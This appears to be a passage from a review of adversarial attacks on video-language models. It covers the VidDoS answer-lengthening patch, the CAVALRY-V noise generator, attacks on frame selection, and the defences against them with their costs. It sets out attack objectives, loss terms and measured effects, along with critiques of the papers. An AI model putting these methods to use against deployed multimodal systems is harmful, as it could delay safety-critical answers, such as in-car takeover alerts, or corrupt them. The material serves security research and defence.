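Averaging tokens can weaken the noise that does get through. If noise shifts one feature of four neighbouring tokens by +2, −2, +1 and −1, the shifts cancel and the average stays the same. If it shifts all four by +2, the average also shifts by +2. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that sampling and averaging dilute faint noise in this way, so they concentrate their attack in a small patch that looks the same in every frame.

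Sampling and compression also mean that video-language models don't process most of a video. Cao and colleagues found that open video-language models often fail to mention harmful content that people can plainly see. A similar mismatch between what a person sees and what a model receives occurs when a PDF's extracted text differs from its displayed page.

### VidDoS, a patch that makes answers longer

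VidDoS, an attack by Tang and colleagues, aims to waste time and computation by making the model's answers longer. A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a token that ends the answer, so a longer answer takes longer to arrive. The attack is white-box and uses a universal perturbation. The attacker trains one patch on a collection of videos, then pastes it into the bottom right corner of any other video.

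The training loss is the sum of three penalties. The first is low when the model gives high probability to a long, repetitive text, with extra weight on the first few tokens. The second is the probability that the answer starts with "Yes", "No" or the end token. The third penalises ending the answer soon after it starts. It is the average of −ln(1 − p) over the first few tokens, where p is the probability of the end token, so it is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and about 0.1 when p is 0.1.

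Tang and colleagues tested three small open models on driving videos and on general questions, and stopped every answer at 512 tokens. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens and delays in seconds, without and with the patch:

| Model | Length, driving | Delay, driving | Length, general | Delay, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 28 → 334 | 1.1 → 9.4 | 89 → 352 | 2.7 → 9.7 |
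| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2 → 395 | 0.2 → 15.6 | 29 → 170 | 1.2 → 6.9 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 2 → 411 | 0.4 → 11.5 | 31 → 463 | 1.1 → 12.7 |

The headline claim that answers grew more than 205-fold comes from the last row, where the normal answer was only two tokens long. The claim that delays grew more than 15-fold seems to be a mistake. On driving videos, Qwen3-VL's delay grew by 15.4 seconds, from 0.16 to 15.57, or about 97-fold.

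The results also vary between experiments, and the paper doesn't explain why. For the same model and driving dataset, it reports an average of 395 tokens in the main test, 173 in the tests of individual design choices and 487 in a test of random word choice.

Two attacks designed for still images barely worked on Qwen3-VL, producing average answers of 2.4 and 5.2 tokens on driving videos. Faint noise had no effect, and answers stayed two tokens long. Tang and colleagues take this as support for their argument about dilution, but the patch also had the advantage of replacing pixels outright, while the noise could change each one only slightly. A fair test would allow both the same total change. The patch is also visible, although the paper's formal description of the attack requires a change too small to notice.

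Larger patches produced longer answers, averaging 95 tokens with a patch of 48 by 48 pixels, 173 with 96 by 96 and 308 with 224 by 224. A patch trained on one driving dataset also worked on another, where LLaVA-NeXT-Video's answers averaged 487 tokens, but on the general questions its answers averaged only 63. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether a patch trained on one model works on another.

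The delays can add up in a system that must finish each answer before starting the next. If a request comes every second and each answer takes five seconds, the first answer arrives five seconds after its request, the second nine and the third 13. Tang and colleagues simulated such a system in a car that asks whether the driver should take over, and compared the delays with the 2.72 seconds a driver needs to regain control. A system that dropped outdated requests would avoid the backlog, but each answer would still be slow.

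### CAVALRY-V, noise that separates the answer from the picture

In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) add faint noise across the whole video to try to make the model's answers wrong. They train a generator to produce noise for each frame, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, twice the usual limit for small images. The trained generator processes up to 300 frames in one pass, so attacking a video several minutes long takes seconds.

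The generator learns by attacking InternVL-2.5-1B, a small open model, and tries to

maximise λ₁ · L_answer + λ₂ · L_visual + λ₃ · L_auxiliary

L_answer is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer. L_visual measures how far the noise moves the model's visual tokens. L_auxiliary measures how far the noise moves the features of a separate, adversarially trained image classifier. This term should help the noise transfer to other models.

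In the first stage of training, the generator learns from about 90 million captioned images, where the instruction is always to describe the picture and the correct answer is the caption. In the second stage, it learns from more varied questions about images and then from video frames. All the frames in a batch come from one video and are paired with the same question, which encourages the generator to produce similar noise for similar frames.

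When Zhang and colleagues moved one frame's noise along with the scene, it differed from the next frame's noise by only 16% of that noise's strength. Noise that follows the scene this closely would probably be hard for the AdvIT detector to catch.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on seven models using MMBench-Video, a set of questions about videos lasting between 30 seconds and six minutes. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 3, so a lower average means a stronger attack:

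| Model | Availability | No attack | Next best attack | CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | Open | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Open | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| QwenVL-2.5-7B | Open | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Aria | Open | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | Open | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Commercial | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Commercial | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

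The paper reports that CAVALRY-V lowered scores by 22.8% more on average than the next best attack. The average drops were 0.16 and 0.13 points on a three-point scale, a difference of about 0.03 points. The models lost between 6% and 14% of their original scores, far less than an image classifier without defences loses under PGD.

The improvement on the commercial models is smaller still, at 0.02 and 0.01 points, and these tests seem to have used only a small part of the benchmark. In the category for invented content, for example, every score for the two commercial models is a multiple of 0.25, which is what four questions would give, while the scores for the open models don't follow this pattern. The drops of about 0.2 points on the commercial models are reasonable evidence that the noise transfers, but the ranking of the attacks could easily change with more questions.

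In one example, the attack's noise made a model mistake a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat, but the model still correctly explained what a non-Newtonian fluid is. It could answer that question using knowledge from training, without using the picture. Such questions make a model look more robust than it is, because a correct answer doesn't show that the model recognised anything in the video.

### Judging an attack without labels

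A video-language model can word the same correct answer in many ways, so an attack has no single label to flip. If the reference answer is "The man is eating", "He is having lunch" may be correct too. An attack that lowers the probability of the reference answer might only change the wording, so somebody has to judge the meaning of the new answer.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade each answer in the CAVALRY-V tests, while Huang and colleagues asked the same model only whether each answer matched the reference. Grades record partial mistakes, but an average grade doesn't show how many answers became wrong. A drop of 0.16 in the average could mean that 16 answers in 100 lost one point each, or that about five fell from 3 to 0. With either method, the judge can also make mistakes. Using the same judge for answers with and without the attack removes some of its bias, but some remains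 if attacked answers are vaguer and harder to grade.

Tang and colleagues avoided the problem because tokens and seconds can be counted. Cao and colleagues asked the models whether a video contained a certain kind of content and recorded each answer as yes or no. This method is simple, but a model can correctly answer "yes" by luck. When they asked for details, models that had correctly answered "yes" often described the wrong scene, and some gave times after the end of the video.

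Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, also used yes-or-no questions but set rules for unclear answers. They counted a refusal as a "yes", assuming the content had triggered the model's safety training, and counted a "yes" that referred to something else in the video as a "no". Counting refusals as "yes" could make a defence look better than it is if the altered frames cause a model to refuse for another reason.

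### Defences and their costs

**Denser sampling** shortens the gaps between sampled frames. Qwen3-VL can sample up to 2,048 frames, or one every 0.3 seconds in a ten-minute video. Compared with sampling eight frames, this takes 256 times as much work to turn frames into tokens. In the VidDoS tests, raising the number of frames from 8 to 16 cut the average answer under attack from 371 to 173 tokens, possibly because the model had more genuine information to offset the patch. But denser sampling also makes a single altered frame more likely to reach the model. If the model samples 2,048 of 18,000 frames, the chance is about 11%.

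**Random sampling** makes the choice of frames harder to predict and takes almost no extra computation. But choosing each frame independently would leave uneven gaps, so eight frames from a ten-minute video would catch a one-minute event 57% of the time, compared with 80% for eight evenly spaced frames with a random starting point. Random sampling can also make the model give different answers to the same question, and it does not protect against noise or a patch that appears in every frame.

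**Content-based sampling** uses the question to choose frames. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, found that this made omissions much rarer when the attacker didn't target the selection. With one selector, the average omission rate was 16.7%, compared with roughly 90% for evenly spaced frames in earlier work. However, the test favoured the selector because the question described exactly what to look for. The system also has to decode and score many more frames than it keeps, typically 60 to 130 to select 32 from a video of about a minute.

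The same study found that an attacker can manipulate the relevance score itself with faint noise, so that the selector skips frames it should keep. Re-encoding uploaded videos at a lower resolution reduced the attack's success rate by 48 percentage points but didn't stop it. Re-encoding also removes fine detail from other users' videos.

**Patch detection** is a natural defence against VidDoS because the patch stays the same while the scene behind it changes. Tang and colleagues didn't test any defence. A detector would have to distinguish the patch from channel logos and dashcam clocks, which also stay in one place. Masking the corner where the patch sits would be simpler, but it would hide anything else there, and the attacker could move the patch. When placed at random positions, the patch still produced answers of 104 tokens.

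Limiting answer length takes less compute. In the VidDoS tests on driving videos, each extra token delayed Qwen3-VL by about 0.04 seconds, so stopping a yes-or-no answer after ten tokens would keep the added delay to about 0.3 seconds. The first ten tokens might not contain the answer, so the system would need a safe default. A service that writes long summaries would need a higher limit.

Purification has the clearest test results, and they are poor. Zhu and colleagues tested eleven defences, including purifiers and patch removers, on the sampled frames of five open models. They used only videos whose harmful content the undefended models had missed, so any detection was an improvement. Average detection rates ranged from 0.1% to 8.2% across models. The choice of model explained 25.4% of the variation in the results, and the choice of defence only 3.1%.

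VideoPure, which cleans a clip partly by checking that its frames follow the motion in the scene, detected 3.4%, compared with an average of 4.2% for the image defences. The sampled frames could be seconds apart, so there was no continuous motion to check. Cleaning the whole video before sampling would avoid this, but at 8.5 seconds per 32 frames, ten minutes of video would take about 80 minutes on one graphics card.

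These results don't show how well purification would work against CAVALRY-V, whose noise is closer to what purifiers are built to remove. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, much of the problem was that information never reached the language model, and no purifier can restore a frame the system didn't sample.

**Less compression** helped more. With two of the defences in place, Zhu and colleagues removed the step that reduces the number of visual tokens. On videos with the content in every frame, the average detection rate rose from 4.8% to 11.0%, with most of the gain coming from two of the five models. Keeping all 196 tokens per frame instead of 49 makes the visual input four times as long. Cao and colleagues suggest running a separate image model on randomly chosen frames without compression, but note that the extra computation may make this impractical.

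Zhu and colleagues left out adversarial training because it changes the model, although adversarially trained image encoders for such systems exist. Adversarial training could make the encoder more resistant to faint noise, but the system would still miss the frames between samples.

### Open and commercial models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models that run on one or two graphics cards. CAVALRY-V is the only one of these attacks with results on commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini, both small versions that newer models have since replaced. The length attack, the attack by Huang and colleagues and the tests of defences used only open models. Cao and colleagues expect commercial models to share the weaknesses because some also sample frames sparsely, but they didn't test any.

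Zhu and colleagues published their tests in September 2026, but the newest of their five models dates from January 2025. The study of content-based sampling tested more recent open models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2. Its attack on the relevance score still succeeded on 84% to 97% of videos on average across all combinations of model and selector. The newer models could give little protection because the selector had already removed the frames before the model received its input. None of these studies tested a commercial model released in 2026, and a provider that samples more densely or checks videos separately could get quite different results.
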